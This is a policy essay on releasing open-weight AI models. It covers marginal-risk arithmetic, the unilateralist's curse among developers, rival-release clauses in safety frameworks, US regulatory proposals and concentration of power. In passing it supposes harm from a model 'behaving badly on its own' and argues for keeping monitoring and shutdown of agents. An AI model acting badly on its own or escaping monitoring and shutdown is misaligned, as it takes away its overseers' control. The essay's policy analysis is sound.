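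Nobody can measure *q* directly, but as a very rough guide, GLM-5.3 succeeded 89% as often as Mythos Preview on Anthropic's first test and 67% as often on its second, both above 0.6. The British finding that most incidents begin in ordinary ways would raise the estimate, while attackers who can run a hosted model but not an open-weight one would lower it. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, so *q* could be close to zero when a closed model appears and above 0.6 half a year later.

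Waiting also helps only if the developer discovers the danger in that time. If the developer detects a harmful model during the first period only 80% of the time, waiting avoids 0.8 × (1 − *q*) × 10 in harm and breaks even at *q* = 0.5.

The value of *q* also depends on the kind of harm. Suppose half of the expected loss of 10 comes from criminals, for whom *q* is 0.9, and half from the model itself behaving badly, for which *q* is 0.1. Waiting avoids a loss of 0.5 from criminals and 4.5 from the model's own behavior. The total of 5 is more than the cost of 4, so the developer should keep the weights private even though criminals already have nearly everything they need.

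### Harmless one at a time

A *q* close to 1 means a release has little marginal risk, which is the standard many developers now use. Thinking Machines published Inkling partly because models of comparable or greater strength were already available. The standard is sensible for a single model, since blocking Inkling would have protected almost nobody, but it causes problems when every developer uses it.

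Suppose two companies have each published a model that lets criminals cause the same losses, and criminals need only one of the models. Deleting one model while the other stayed available would prevent none of the losses, so each company can truthfully say that its own release adds no risk. Together, though, the two releases are responsible for all of the losses.

Comparing a new model with existing ones can also lead to circular reasoning. Özcan and colleagues describe a tight loop in which an open-weight model of similar ability soon follows each closed release. The open model's publisher can cite the closed model as proof that the capability already exists, and the next closed developer can then cite the open model to justify relaxing its safeguards. Total risk rises even though each company adds little to the risk that already existed.

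A regulator could use a fixed baseline, which moves only when defences improve, to see how far total risk had risen. It would be a bad rule for individual releases, because it would block harmless models long after attackers had better ones. A developer can use marginal risk to decide about its own model, as long as someone else is responsible for the total risk.

Two models with equal scores can also differ in how easy they are to use, which is why Thinking Machines considered that too. One model might need a rack of expensive processors while the other runs on a laptop.

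### Five developers who must all hold back

Suppose five developers each have a model that would be harmful if published, and each is 90% likely to hold it back, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one model is published. For a 90% chance that none is published, each developer would have to be about 98% likely to hold back.

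The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, and each has to estimate whether it would be beneficial. Their estimates will differ by chance, and the most optimistic person acts, so the group acts too often even if its average judgement is right. This can happen without greed or carelessness, although commercial pressure makes it worse.

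The philosophers' remedy is for each person to give weight to what the others think, for example by acting only if most of the group agrees. If each of the five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe, requiring a majority to approve any release cuts the chance of a mistaken release from 41% to just under 1%. The real improvement would be smaller because developers read the same research and use similar tests, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

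A developer's guess about its rivals also affects its decision. With four rivals who are each 90% likely to hold back, the chance that at least one publishes is 34%. If one such release would cause all the harm anyway, *q* is 0.34 and waiting is worthwhile. If each rival is only 80% likely to hold back, *q* rises to 0.59, almost the break-even point. At 75% it is 0.68, and the developer has a reason to publish first. A small loss of trust can therefore lead several developers to stop waiting because each expects the others to.

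### Shared rules for staging

Developers could protect that trust by agreeing on common rules. They might use the same outside tests, wait for a minimum period after defenders get access, and let an independent panel decide on any model above a set level of ability. Each developer would then have less reason to fear that waiting only helps a rival.

The secrecy around PHP2Shell gives some idea of how such an agreement might fare. Calif, OpenAI, Wiz and the PHP team all knew about a flaw that threatened much of the web, and they kept it quiet for 70 days after Calif reported it. It leaked two days before the planned release. Silcock writes that the PHP Foundation blamed Calif, which had let out a video of the attack, and Chainguard, a company that published fixes six hours too early. Cooperation gave PHP time to prepare, but it broke down even though nobody openly rejected the agreement.

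An agreement about models would be harder to keep. The PHP researchers gained credit by waiting for the fix, whereas an AI company that waits may lose customers. Competition authorities might also object if rivals agreed on when to launch products. A government could set the rules instead, but it would need other governments to cooperate, because the leading open-weight models come from China.

### Clauses for when a rival goes first

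OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Before Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in 2026, the policy had a similar clause, under which the company would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

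Such clauses rightly reflect the limits of one company's restraint, but they also bring back the problem of marginal risk. If OpenAI relaxes a safeguard because of GLM-5.3, the next company may relax one because of OpenAI, and each can show that it added little risk. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective slows this process but does not set a minimum level of protection, since safeguards can be stronger than those of a model with almost none and still be weak.

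A better clause would let a provider relax only the restrictions whose purpose the rival's release has defeated. After GLM-5.3, a provider could reasonably stop blocking defensive code review that GLM-5.3 performs just as well. That release gives it no reason to weaken the security of its own weights, stop monitoring its agents or give up the ability to shut them down. The provider should also have to show that the two models are equivalent by running the same tests with the same effort on both, since a rival's launch announcement would not be enough evidence.

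### American proposals and their limits

US policy has so far put more demands on closed models than on open ones. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open weights at that time and recommended monitoring their risks. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk does not appear to cover open-source models. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require providers to be able to shut a model down, which no publisher can do to a downloaded copy. If only closed developers face reviews and delays, attackers and some customers will have an incentive to move to models that nobody reviews.

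Dario Amodei has proposed regulating open-weight models too. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, an assessment by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds his cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated actors. It recommends basing rules on a model's capabilities and on enforceable controls, not on openness alone. Such rules would allow small, harmless models and apply the same tests to closed models whose restricted abilities can be reached through jailbreaks.

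Enforcement is the weakest part of any such proposal. An American law could stop Amazon from publishing a model, but it could not stop Moonshot or remove copies from computers in other countries. The most practical target may be the companies that rent out processors, because most users of the largest open-weight models depend on them. These companies could check their customers and watch for attacks. This would hinder criminals with little money, but states could buy their own chips, and smaller models would soon be able to do the same work on less hardware.

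R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that guarding a model, even perfectly, does not contain its capability. It describes how people reproduced a restricted model's ability by coordinating several agents on a shared task. The think tank therefore wants the United States to focus on using open models well. The argument is strong against permanent restrictions but weaker against short ones, because defenders can use the time it takes others to build such a system.

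### Who gets to decide

Even if it could be enforced, a rule that only approved developers may offer the strongest models, and only to approved users, would give a few companies and officials great influence over everyone else. In Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says preventing this concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* accepts that keeping out malicious actors may be part of the solution, but calls the current restrictions excessive and likely to harm security in the long run.

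Companies on both sides of this debate have a commercial stake in it. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models, and Artzi notes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia benefits when many customers train and run models and none is big enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business is sharing models. Artzi still thinks there are good reasons for openness, including the value of having many different models in use. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence, but they don't show which side is right.

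Making restrictions expire can partly address both concerns. A developer or regulator that limits access to delay attackers could state which open-weight test result would end the limit, and set a latest date in case nobody runs the test. A company that wanted to keep the restriction would then have to justify it on other grounds, such as evidence that the model behaves badly on its own. Without an expiry rule, a company can keep deciding who may use a powerful tool for years after attackers can get an equivalent one elsewhere.
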